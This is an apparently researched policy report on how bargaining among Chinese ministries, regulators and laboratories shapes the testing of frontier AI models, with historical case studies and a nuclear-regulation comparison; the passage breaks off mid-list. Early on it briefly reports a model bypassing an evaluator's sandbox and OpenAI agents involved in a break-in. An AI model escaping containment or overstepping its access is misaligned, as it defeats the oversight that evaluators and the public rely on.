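# How Bargaining Among Chinese Agencies Shapes the Testing of Advanced AI Models

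## Which Chinese bodies test advanced AI models

China has no single agency in charge of testing its most advanced AI models. Ministries, Communist Party bodies, standards committees, state laboratories and universities each run tests or write the rules for them, and their mandates overlap. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a briefing on planned US-China talks about AI safety, concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot develop models in or close to that class.

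A Chinese safety framework of September 2024 described a future loss of control, meaning an AI system acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily correct or stop. President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). After Xi met Donald Trump in May 2026, preparations for talks on AI gave American officials a reason to ask which Chinese body could discuss testing with them.

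### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. SALAD-Bench, a benchmark from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, covers toxic text, manipulation of users, and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Fangsheng, a testing platform at a government think tank, scores answers for gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". It also checks output for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 review of Chinese institutions comparable to the British and American AI safety institutes, treats these two items as a possible sign of concern about loss of control over AI.

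The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in AI policy officials long applied it mainly to content security, the official term for keeping politically or legally forbidden material out of a system's output. A Chinese "AI safety test" may therefore examine what a chatbot writes about Taiwan, whether it would help someone make a pathogen, or both. Helping to make a pathogen is an extreme risk, a category that includes help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, AI-aided cyberattacks and loss of control.

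Some dangers don't show up when a model only answers questions. To test for them, evaluators put the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, give it tools and a task, and watch what it does. In August 2026, Moonshot's model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. Other tests need people with first-hand knowledge of the danger. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. Even a laboratory with excellent AI engineers may have nobody with the clearance or knowledge to judge a model's answers on these subjects.

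Many leading Chinese models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters. In July 2026, a government spokesman said Chinese models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Open models can help defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models proved less useful. But users can also modify and redistribute open models with little oversight, and the developer cannot recall the copies if a later test finds a serious danger.

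### Access, authority and credibility

To reduce extreme risks, an outside evaluator needs pre-deployment access, which means it can test a model before the developer releases it or publishes its weights. Testing afterwards still informs users and researchers, but it leaves the release decision with the developer.

Someone must also have binding authority, which is the legal power to require a test and to delay, restrict or stop a release based on the results. The evaluator does not need this power if a regulator receives the findings and can act on them.

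Finally, credibility abroad is whether foreign governments and experts would rely on a Chinese body's test results. People around the world use Chinese models, so foreign governments have an interest in the findings, but they have reasons to doubt a body that answers to the Chinese state or to the developer.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the government but cannot license or block them. It has voluntary arrangements to evaluate advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The Asia Society uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for this split between the bodies that can test models and those that have power over them, and finds a version of it in both China and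 the United States.

### Four kinds of institution

The legal form of a Chinese body goes a long way towards determining what it can order others to do.

A Party commission is a high-level Communist Party body, chaired by senior leaders, that coordinates ministries in one policy area. The commissions seldom write detailed requirements, though their direction and approval matter a great deal. Almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries and agencies below them, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a Carnegie Endowment researcher's guide to the bureaucracy. Each commission has an office for its daily work. A state agency may double as that office, which gives it direct access to the leadership that an ordinary ministry lacks.

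A ministry reports to the State Council, China's cabinet. It can issue binding rules in its own field but cannot give orders to another body of equal rank.

The research institutes under the ministries employ engineers and own test platforms. These institutes advise, test and certify. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that companies probably submit models to Fangsheng largely for commercial reasons, since a good score helps them win customers.

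A standards committee brings together specialists from agencies, institutes and companies to write technical documents. These can describe a test in great detail, but compliance is often voluntary until a regulator includes the standard in its own requirements. TC260, the main committee for AI safety, formally belongs to the national standards administration, whose initials follow the committee's name on the cover of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). In practice, it takes direction from the internet regulator. According to the preface, the committee prepared the framework under that regulator's guidance, and Sheehan counts the committee among the regulator's subordinate organisations.

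### The regulators and ministries

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data and leads the drafting of the country's binding AI rules. It controls the filing process, a registration and security assessment that a public generative AI service must complete before launch, which gives it more power over releases than any other body described here. The CAC also serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose chairman, Cai Qi, is Xi's chief of staff. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why the agency's tests have mostly concerned political content. Sheehan finds, however, that over roughly the past two years the agency has taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents.

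Two technical bodies do much of the CAC's detailed work. TC260 writes the standards that companies check their models against, and has a new working group on AI safety that Sheehan expects to become important for frontier risks. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, coordinates responses to cyber incidents and published the 2025 edition of the safety framework jointly with TC260. For the 2026 edition, TC260 also brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own data and technology support centre, and other institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

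The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI. It co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and supplies much of the technical work behind them. Its most important institute for this work is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which runs Fangsheng and has tested AI systems for outside clients since 2018. CAICT also manages an industry alliance and a ministry laboratory for AI evaluation. Another MIIT think tank, CCID, works on AI policy. MIIT also has influence through standards. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that officials at a press conference with MIIT's vice-minister said China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards. That total covers AI in general and does not measure work on frontier risks.

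The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) handles funding and scientific advice. It led the national AI plan of 2017, funds major research projects and, since a reorganisation in 2023, has housed the office of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. Its role in domestic regulation has shrunk. For example, MOST led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews in sensitive fields of science, but MIIT took the lead when the government turned them into a final regulation in 2025.

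Both security ministries have expertise in cyberattacks. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police, enforces network security in companies through its cybersecurity bureau. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the intelligence service, takes part in testing for software vulnerabilities, though how far this extends to Chinese frontier models is not public. MSS minister Chen Yixin wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

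The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) represents China in international talks, and its arms control department coordinates the ministry's AI policy. The ministry cannot test models itself and, in the Asia Society's assessment, lacks the rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI at home. A Chinese diplomat could therefore agree to exchange test results that only other ministries could provide.

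### Laboratories, universities and Concordia AI

The Shanghai AI Lab comes closest to being an evaluator of extreme risks, although it builds models itself and its main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical advances. Besides SALAD-Bench, it runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with Concordia AI, a Beijing non-governmental organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers.

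The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) builds AI models and tests them through its FlagEval platform. It has also co-hosted meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists discussed catastrophic risks. The US government put BAAI on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025, which complicates official contact. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance was founded in February 2025. Its head, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI.

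Tsinghua University contributes people more than test equipment. Its Institute for AI International Governance does policy research, and the institute's dean, Xue Lan, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. Several of these institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that represents China abroad as the country's AI safety institute but runs no tests of its own.

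The table below lists these functions, based mainly on Sheehan, the Asia Society and *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. It includes the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, whose unusual position needs a longer explanation. A dash means these sources describe no significant role.

| Body | Makes rules | Writes standards | Runs tests | Funds | Represents China abroad |
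|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Lead author | Through TC260 | Oversees pre-launch tests | – | Limited |
| TC260 | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| CNCERT | – | Contributes | Technical support | – | – |
| MIIT | Co-signs | Industry standards | Through CAICT | – | Joins delegations |
| CAICT | – | Contributes | Yes | – | Expert exchanges |
| NDRC | Co-signs | – | – | Yes | Increasingly |
| MOST | Advises leaders | – | – | Yes | Summits |
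| MPS | Enforces | – | – | – | – |
| MSS | – | – | Software vulnerabilities | – | – |
| MFA | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Lab | – | Contributes | Yes | – | Expert exchanges |
| BAAI | – | Contributes | Yes | – | Expert exchanges |
| Beijing Institute | – | – | Building capacity | – | Expert exchanges |
| Tsinghua institute | Advises | – | – | – | Expert exchanges |
| Concordia AI | – | – | Joint work with Shanghai AI Lab | – | Expert exchanges |

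### The NDRC as coordinator

Since 2023, the NDRC appears to have coordinated the many bodies involved. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace earlier leadership of AI policy from MOST, which dominated between 2017 and early 2020, to the CAC during the crackdown on technology companies that followed. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 convinced China's leaders that the country had fallen behind. With the economy also weak, they gave more weight to growth and brought in the NDRC, the planning agency. For the period after early 2025, Singer and Sheehan list the key agencies as "TBD".

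Outsiders know about the NDRC's coordinating role mainly from people inside the system. Sheehan writes that the top leadership apparently assigned the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across departments, but never made the assignment formal or public. He heard one account, which he could not confirm, that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group drawn from across the government, and he describes parts of his map as informed speculation. The claim that CnAISDA sits under the NDRC also comes from people Sheehan and others spoke to. The Asia Society mentions a reported leading group on semiconductors with its office at the NDRC, which includes an organisation for AI, but does not explain how that organisation might direct the CAC or MIIT.

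The documentary record is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The NDRC is listed second among the signatories of the July 2023 generative AI regulation, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. According to Singer and Sheehan, signature order is one measure of influence in the Chinese system and affects budgets and careers. The pattern has continued. In May 2026, the consultancy Trivium China reported that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT had jointly issued policy opinions on AI agents. The NDRC has also promoted a procedure for assessing how new regulations affect the economy, including business confidence. If agencies follow it, a proposal for compulsory frontier testing would have to pass an economic review before it became a rule.

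Part of the NDRC's work is entirely public. In 2025 the State Council issued *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), a plan to spread AI through the economy. GMT8 Press' *Promote the intelligent development of all elements of the industry* (2025) reports that NDRC officials then announced that the commission would strengthen its leadership and overall coordination of the effort. This mandate is to get AI into use, and it does not make the NDRC responsible for deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

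NDRC officials have nevertheless begun to speak about safety. In July 2026 the commission's spokesman promised faster work on a national AI law. In November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its high-technology department, cited several AI safety incidents around the world that year and called for joint research on safety standards and closer cooperation on warnings and vulnerability reports, according to Eastmoney's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (2026). The Asia Society still thinks the NDRC is mainly interested in data centres and industrial policy, and does not consider it primarily a technical agency. It is not publicly known whether the NDRC can settle a dispute between the CAC and MIIT over who tests frontier models, or whether it has ever tried.

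## The theory of bargaining inside the Chinese state

Scholars of Chinese politics often explain divided responsibilities of this kind with fragmented authoritarianism, the theory that policy below the top leadership results from bargaining among bodies that cannot command one another. They developed it in the 1980s from studies of dams, coal mines and oil fields. They disagree about how well it describes China under Xi Jinping, who has concentrated much power in the Communist Party's central bodies.

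### The energy studies of the 1980s

*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992) reports that foreign researchers relied mostly on Chinese documents and interviews with refugees until the end of the 1970s. Many of these researchers explained policy by the top leaders' wishes or rivalries. Others pictured a "cellular" society in which localities could frustrate almost any order from Beijing. Economic reform then opened the ministries that dealt with foreign business, and scholars could ask officials how particular decisions were made.

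Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, two American political scientists, used this access to study energy. The US Department of Commerce funded the work with a $225,000 grant, according to Lieberthal's curriculum vitae, and published their report, *Bureaucratic politics and Chinese energy development* (1986). The theory takes its name and shape from the book that followed, *Policy Making in China*, first published in 1988. In it, they described the top leaders and their staff offices, then the commissions, ministries and banks with a stake in energy, and traced decisions on petroleum between 1959 and 1984, the Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze, coal in Shanxi province and the development of the South China Sea.

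A tax reform in Shanxi is an example of bargaining between the central government and a province. Fourteen large coal mines used to hand all their profits to the provincial government. Under the new system they paid a tax to the central government instead, and the province lost the income. Beijing got its reform, but compensated Shanxi by reducing the revenue it collected from the province.

The Three Gorges Dam took much longer. Leaders approved it in principle in 1958 and again in April 1984, each time leaving details such as height, cost and resettlement for later. In May 1983 Yao Yilin, who headed the State Planning Commission, complained that ministries and localities had been arguing about the height for more than twenty years. Construction began only in 1994, according to *Environment and Resettlement Politics in China* (2004).

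Lieberthal and Lampton's volume grew out of a 1988 conference that tested the theory outside energy and investment. In his introduction, Lieberthal divides the Chinese state into six clusters of organisations: economic, propaganda and education, personnel, civilian coercion, military, and the Party's territorial committees. He acknowledges that nearly all the research behind the theory came from the economic cluster, and that scholars had seldom been able to interview anyone above the rank of vice-minister. The chapters on education, personnel and the military found much less bargaining. Lieberthal concludes that bargaining is more likely when tangible resources are at stake, both sides need each other, and the rules for deciding are neither fixed nor clear.

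The bodies that might test frontier AI models come from several of these clusters. MIIT and the NDRC are economic agencies of the kind the theory describes best. The CAC has close ties to the propaganda system, and the two security ministries belong to the coercive cluster, which the 1992 volume barely covers. Lieberthal's three conditions still fit much of the work of testing. Laboratories and computing budgets are tangible, the CAC needs technical help from other bodies, and no public rule settles who should evaluate extreme risks.

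### How the bargaining works

Every Chinese state or Party body has a formal bureaucratic rank, and a ministry cannot give orders to bodies of equal rank. A minister has the same rank as a provincial governor. The CAC, MIIT, MOST and the NDRC all hold ministerial rank, so none of them can order another to hand over its test platform or accept other agencies' test results.

Two lines of authority also cross in the Chinese state. Ministries' authority runs from Beijing down to bureaus in the provinces, cities and counties, while territorial governments have authority over everything within their borders. Officials call the vertical lines *tiao* and the territorial ones *kuai*. A city's industry bureau belongs to both, and in practice it matters which of its two superiors can give it orders.

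In a leadership relation (*lingdao guanxi*), the higher body can issue binding instructions and usually influences the lower body's budget and appointments. In a professional relation (*yewu guanxi*), the higher body offers guidance that the lower one may set aside. Local bureaus have commonly had a leadership relation with the local government and only a professional one with their ministry. A ministry in Beijing can therefore write a sound technical rule but have to rely on officials whose promotion depends on a mayor to enforce it.

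The sponsor of a policy has to look for terms that everyone with an effective veto will accept. Lampton's chapter in Lieberthal and Lampton describes this process at the Danjiangkou Dam on the Han River in central China. The State Council approved plans for a 175-metre dam in 1958. A higher dam would supply more electricity and irrigation water but also flood more land and displace more people. In 1965 the planners settled on 152 metres. Hubei and Henan, the provinces that shared the reservoir, wanted a higher dam. In 1966 the central government agreed to 162 metres but kept the water at 145 metres, the level intended for the lower dam, until officials could resettle the people whom higher water would displace.

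The provinces then bargained with each other. Hubei stood to gain most of the flood protection and electricity, while Henan had fewer benefits and a large share of the displaced people. Hubei agreed to take in 80,000 of them. Henan was the poorer and weaker province, but Lampton thinks it did well because every year of delay exposed Hubei to more floods and left its factories short of power. An agency with little to offer on AI testing would have similar leverage if the others needed its signature.

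Bargaining also distorts information. Lampton proposes an "iron law" under which a ministry or locality almost always exaggerates the burden a proposal will place on it, plays down the benefits it will receive, and produces one-sided data in support. At Danjiangkou, where the central government paid localities for each displaced person, local officials counted 390,000 people and the central government counted 356,000. A Chinese ministry's account of its own testing capacity, or of a rival's, deserves caution for the same reason.

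When the parties cannot agree, they refer the dispute to the next level up. Senior leaders don't always settle it, because they may lack the technical knowledge, disagree among themselves or have more pressing business. Lampton describes them as overwhelmed by quarrels from below. Bo Yibo, a veteran economic leader, tried to combine Shanghai's main shipyards into one corporation, but two ministries refused to give up their yards. After several trips to Shanghai, Bo won their consent by making a vice-minister from one ministry head of the corporation and a vice-minister from the other head of its board. A new organisation may therefore look like a merger while its parent ministries keep much of their influence.

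Even a firm decision may have uneven effects. Melanie Manion's chapter on the retirement of officials finds that middle-level administrators treat a vague or flexible policy as no policy. They comply more readily when leaders issue clear, detailed and consistent instructions. At the Danjiangkou dam, ministries kept reopening the question of whether flood control, electricity or irrigation should come first. Officials were still debating whether to raise the dam in 1989, fifteen years after construction ended.

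### The arithmetic of consent

A simple calculation shows why the number of vetoes matters. Suppose that a proposal for compulsory frontier-model testing needs the consent of five agencies, that each has an 80% chance of agreeing, and that each decides independently. The chance that all five agree is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

Five agencies that each lean strongly towards a proposal would still block it about two times in three. The chance of the proposal passing would be 51% with three agencies and 21% with seven.

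Real agencies do not decide independently, mainly because they watch the same leaders. Suppose there is an even chance that the top leadership backs the proposal, and each agency agrees with a probability of 95% if it does and 65% if it doesn't. Each agency still agrees 80% of the time on average. But the chance of unanimous consent is 77% with the leadership's backing and 12% without it, which averages to about 44%, compared with 33% if the agencies decided independently.

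Agencies also trade concessions and rewrite drafts until the objections stop. A sponsor who fails can try again, and three independent attempts with a 33% chance each would give about a 70% chance of at least one success. But one ministry's objection may encourage others to object. If each of five agencies agrees 80% of the time, the chance that all five agree could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how their decisions are related. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the probabilities for Chinese AI agencies.

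The number of agencies that signed China's early AI regulations did not determine how quickly the rules were finished. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) records that the CAC alone issued the draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and that four bodies signed the final version that December. Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other AI-generated media, had only three signatories but took ten months, from January to November 2022. The 2023 generative AI regulation had seven signatories and took about three months. Some of the bargaining may be over by the time the CAC publishes a draft, and leaders can hurry the rest when they consider a subject urgent.

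### How outsiders join in

The energy studies dealt with bargaining among officials. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, argues that outsiders had since learned to take part. Mertha calls these outsiders policy entrepreneurs, meaning people who put time, money or reputation into promoting a policy they favour. They include journalists, activists and officials from agencies with a minor role in an issue. Mertha bases the argument on about 80 interviews about hydropower, most of which concern three dams in south-western China.

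In August 2003, a meeting called by the NDRC took two days to approve a plan for 13 hydropower stations on the Nu River in Yunnan. Huadian, the state company in charge, then hurried to get the State Council's approval before a law on environmental impact assessments came into force on 1 December. Mou Guangfeng, an official at the environmental agency, felt too weak to stop the plan alone and turned to an activist, Wang Yongchen. Activists, scientists and journalists campaigned against the project, and Huadian missed its deadline. Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the plan in February 2004.

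At Dujiangyan, opponents of a dam presented it as a threat to a 2,000-year-old irrigation system. This gave the cultural relics authorities a reason to object, and the Sichuan government cancelled the project. At Pubugou, between 50,000 and 100,000 residents occupied the site to protest the compensation they were offered. The government treated the protest as a threat to social stability, the police cracked down, and construction started only a year late. Mertha attributes the difference mainly to how opponents framed each issue. It also mattered that the successful campaigns gave an agency with a relevant mandate a reason to intervene.

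Three dams in one region are a narrow basis for a general claim, so Mertha added a case from foreign trade, where one would expect outsiders to have little influence. Huang Fajing, who made cigarette lighters in Wenzhou, campaigned against a European child-safety standard after several government offices had turned him away. He found an ally in the Commerce Ministry's new Fair Trade Bureau, which was looking for its first case. Beijing then sent delegations to Europe that included Huang, and won changes to the standard.

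Outsiders have influenced Chinese AI rules in much the same way. A 2020 magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms endangered couriers, and within a year regulators had added protections for them to the draft algorithm rules. According to Sheehan, technology companies persuaded officials to say "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes". A group such as Concordia AI might influence frontier testing if it found an agency that wanted to oversee it. Companies can also lobby, and they have more at stake than such groups do.

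### Centralisation under Xi

Xi became Party leader in November 2012, and his critics and admirers agree that he has strengthened the Party centre. In January 2017 the leadership created a commission, chaired by Xi, for military-civil fusion, the policy of developing technology jointly for military and civilian use. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021), published by the Japan Forum on International Relations, points out that Hu Jintao's leadership had not managed to set up any body linking the government and the military for this purpose.

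Two broad reorganisations followed. In March 2018 the leadership turned several leading groups, which were small coordinating bodies of senior officials, into permanent Party commissions, including the cyberspace commission, whose office is the CAC. The same plan moved the centre that runs CNCERT, the computer emergency response body, from MIIT to the CAC. It also merged several market regulators into one administration, which took charge of the national standards body.

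In the reorganisation of March 2023, MOST gained the office of the new Central Science and Technology Commission but lost several functions, including its work on high-technology industry, which went to MIIT. A new National Data Administration under the NDRC took over some of the CAC's duties, such as coordinating the sharing of data resources. Wang and Hou's *Is China’s Leadership Pushing for More National Control?* describes related reforms intended to strengthen the central government's control over money and local compliance.

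These transfers fit poorly with a strict version of the bargaining theory, because they show that the leadership can move a technical body from one ministry to another. But they did not put AI under a single agency. Cyberspace, science and data each ended up with its own, stronger central body, and frontier AI falls within the field of all three.

*China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) applies the case for centralisation directly to AI. Its argument is based on securitisation, which means treating a subject as a matter of national security. Bartley thinks that decentralised competition continues where the economy is the main concern, but that when leaders class a technology as strategically vital, the Party takes central control and makes ministries, companies and research institutes comply. The main example is semiconductors, where China aimed to meet 70% of its own needs by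 2025 but met an estimated 30% in 2024. Local governments had pursued AI for its economic potential and paid less attention to the central government's security aims. Beijing tightened its coordination from 2022, and in July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local officials for "reckless investment".

Bartley concludes that a hybrid of the two models fits best, and does not claim that fragmentation has ended. The evidence concerns chips, data centres and investment, and most of it is about Beijing's difficulties with local governments. It does little to show whether the CAC and MIIT can agree on who should test a model for dangerous capabilities. Xi was also still complaining about poor coordination in 2025, so the earlier centralisation had not fixed it.

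*China's “Soft” Centralization*, Mertha's 2005 article, examines regulators that Beijing had put under provincial control to stop cities and counties from protecting local businesses. The reform shifted divisions between places to divisions between functional bureaucracies. A stronger central government could likewise discipline Hangzhou or Shenzhen while leaving the ministries in Beijing as divided as before.

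The Japan Forum on International Relations found something similar in military-civil fusion. Even with Xi's commission in place, the NDRC, the agency for state-owned companies and the military did not appear to share the same goals. The essay treats the outcome as unsettled and calls for a "version 3.0" of the theory that gives more weight to hierarchy and to individual leaders. Brødsgaard has suggested "integrated fragmentation" as a revision. In the China Leadership Monitor's *Interview with Xueguang Zhou* (2020), the interviewer describes a paradox in the sociologist's work, which is that Beijing centralises nearly all power, yet local governments keep wide discretion in practice.

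The original theory also allowed for a powerful centre. In 1992 Lieberthal wrote that fragmentation was worst between the ministries and the provinces and that power above them was highly concentrated. He saw no rule that could stop the top leaders from redistributing authority. Sheehan found that Xi and other leaders gave general direction on AI, but that mid-level officials, academics and companies shaped the regulations. That study covers the CAC's rules on algorithms and synthetic media, and frontier testing could turn out differently if Xi took a personal interest.

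Xi's centralisation does not refute the theory, but it leaves open why leaders who could move CNCERT have not also named one evaluator for frontier models, as they presumably could. A supporter of the bargaining theory can reply that the leaders were busy, or that the ministries had not yet exhausted their arguments. But if supporters treat a quick decision as evidence that leaders cared and a slow one as evidence that agencies bargained, the theory can explain any outcome, so it needs to be tested against alternatives.

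### Three rival explanations

Leaders may divide work among agencies on purpose. Mao Zedong changed the powers of different bureaucracies to keep them responsive to him. In the 1980s Premier Zhao Ziyang set up research institutes that competed with the ministries to persuade him, which made him less dependent on any ministry for information. Probe International (1994), a Canadian group that campaigned against the Three Gorges Dam, accused the dam's supporters of "divide and rule", but it was describing their tactics against opponents, not the design of agencies. For AI, deliberate division would mean that leaders assign overlapping tasks, compare the results and reject mergers that the ministries would accept. The explanation fails if leaders ask for a single evaluator and ministries resist.

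The technology may be too young for settled responsibilities. Officials can hardly give one agency a precise duty to run tests that researchers are still inventing. *Truncated Decision Making and Deliberative Implementation* (Xue and Zhao, 2018), one of whose authors now chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, describes how the government often handles urgent problems by making a quick decision with little consultation and working out the details gradually, as it did when it reformed coal mining. An AI accident might likewise lead to a hasty general order, followed by years of refinement. If so, mandates should become clearer as testing methods mature, other countries should have similar gaps, and older technologies, such as nuclear power, should by now have clearer lines of responsibility. The American testing body, CAISI, lacks binding powers, which fits this explanation.

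A third possibility is that Beijing has already decided that content security matters most. Both regulations in Sheehan's study began with worries about online content. The news app Toutiao let algorithms choose stories for its readers, which threatened the Party's ability to choose them, and face-swapping videos drew attention to deepfakes. Chen and Xu show in *State, Society, and Market* how China adapts its existing tools for governing the internet to AI, although they think commercial interests and social values also shape the rules. A state that began with internet controls would build its AI tests around them. It would have strict, well-staffed tests for political content and leave extreme risks to research laboratories and voluntary documents, even if no ministry had blocked anything. The CAC's recent interest in cyberattacks and AI agents is some evidence that this priority is not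 fixed.

| Explanation | Signs in its favour | Signs against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining among equals | Ministries duplicate tests, weaken each other's drafts, refer disputes upward, or settle for a loose network such as CnAISDA | No ministry wants the task, or leaders give it to one agency quickly and without concessions |
| Deliberate division | Leaders assign overlapping tasks, compare rival findings and reject mergers | Leaders ask for one evaluator and ministries resist |
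| Youth of the technology | Mandates become clearer as methods settle; other countries have similar gaps | The gaps remain long after experts agree on how to test |
| Priority for content security | The same agencies run binding content tests but leave tests for extreme risks voluntary | Regulators require tests for extreme risks and act on the results |

Some evidence will fit more than one row. A voluntary standard on loss of control could be a weak compromise between ministries, an early attempt by officials who are still learning the subject, or a sign that leaders worry more about political speech. The CAC and MIIT have the same rank in both kinds of testing, so if they cooperate readily on content but not on extreme risks, equal rank alone cannot explain the difference. If ministries are still contesting the evaluation of extreme risks several years after Xi's call in July 2026 for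 human control of AI, a lack of interest at the top will be a less plausible explanation, and the case for bargaining or deliberate division will be stronger.

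## What nuclear power, medicines, wireless standards and software flaws show

Several Chinese bodies have had overlapping claims to authority over nuclear power, medicines, wireless standards and software flaws, as the theory of fragmented authoritarianism would predict. This suggests that the youth of AI may not be the only reason responsibility for testing it is divided. China has had a nuclear safety regulator since 1984 and has rebuilt its drug regulator several times since 1998. Its ministries and companies fought over wireless standards in the 2000s, and several of its agencies now collect reports of the same software flaws. But the four fields ended up with very different levels of access for inspectors, legal power and credibility abroad.

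### Nuclear safety

The National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), which licenses and inspects China's civil reactors, works alongside stronger bodies that want more reactors built. NucNet's *New safety rules have major implications for nuclear in China*, which reports an analysis by Hui Zhang and Shangui Zhao, lists three major nuclear safety regulators since 2008: the China Atomic Energy Authority, under MIIT; the National Energy Administration, under the NDRC; and the NNSA, under the environment ministry. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) called the NDRC the most politically powerful ministry and the environment ministry much weaker. It blamed this imbalance and infighting for delays in overhauling nuclear oversight.

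Provinces and state companies also had a lot at stake. By 2010, 16 provinces, regions and municipalities had announced plans for nuclear plants, as Xu Yi-chong recounts in Global Asia (2012). Between 2006 and 2011, Hunan province paid for roads, telecommunications, water and power lines at Taohuajiang, where it hoped to host a plant. Scientists were still debating whether China should build reactors inland, and the local government used its investment to bargain with Beijing. Political pressure from France and Guangdong province also led China to adopt a French reactor design without proper international bidding. Each additional design made the NNSA's work harder, since its staff had to understand all of them.

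The government founded the NNSA in 1984 and made it a department of the environmental agency in 1998. In July 2010 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for nuclear power, sent 22 experts to review China's regulatory system. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010) noted that the document establishing the NNSA under the new environment ministry made it "a name rather than a real body". Its headquarters department had 59 staff, and the vice-minister in charge also ran a large ecology department. The NNSA needed more capacity to check operators' safety calculations itself.

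The NNSA did not deal directly with the IAEA. The CAEA, which oversees the nuclear industry, handled the contacts. The CAEA was also solely responsible for reporting Chinese incidents to an international database, and the NNSA did not have to contribute. The reviewers nevertheless found nothing in the formal reporting lines that might put undue pressure on the NNSA's decisions. Their finding is compatible with the Carnegie Endowment's assessment, which was about political weight, something an organisation chart doesn't show.

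The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011 changed the NNSA's position. Five days later, the State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear projects, halted four approved projects due to start construction that year, and ordered inspections of every nuclear facility. The NNSA, the National Energy Administration and the earthquake agency carried out the inspections between March and October with more than 300 experts. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Report to China* (2016), the inspectors found that some plants had no guides for managing a severe accident, or had only part of them. The Qinshan plant on the east coast lacked adequate protection against extreme floods.

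The NNSA then set requirements for each operating plant. Qinshan had to seal doors, windows and cable openings against water in 2011, and install an additional diesel generator by the end of 2013. The IAEA called the completion of such improvements within three years "exemplary". The NNSA's requirements were binding, but it was the cabinet that had decided to stop approving new plants.

The NNSA then gained staff and money. Between 2010 and 2016, its headquarters grew from 59 to 85 people, its regional offices from 100 to 331, and its technical support centre from 162 to 600. The IAEA's 2010 report gives higher starting figures of 200 for the regional offices and 230 for the technical centre, so the growth may have been smaller. The annual budget for nuclear and radiation safety regulation rose from 11 million to 45 million yuan. The NNSA also got a new research base costing about 749 million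 yuan, though it needed the NDRC's approval to build it.

The 2016 figures add up to 1,016 people for 56 reactors in operation or under construction, or about 18 per reactor. New Security Beat reports that the NNSA had 1,100 staff in 2020, a third of the American regulator's workforce. By July 2025, China was operating 59 reactors and building another 32. If staffing had stayed at its 2020 level, there would have been about 12 people per reactor.

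The NNSA's access to nuclear plants is extensive. Its inspectors live near the sites they supervise, and at the plant that the IAEA visited in 2016 they could stay for no more than five years, a limit meant to keep them from growing too close to the operator. The National People's Congress' *Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires an operator to obtain the regulator's permission at several stages:

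1. Before choosing a site, the operator submits a safety analysis of the location.
2. Before construction, it submits a preliminary safety analysis of the plant, along with environmental and quality documents.
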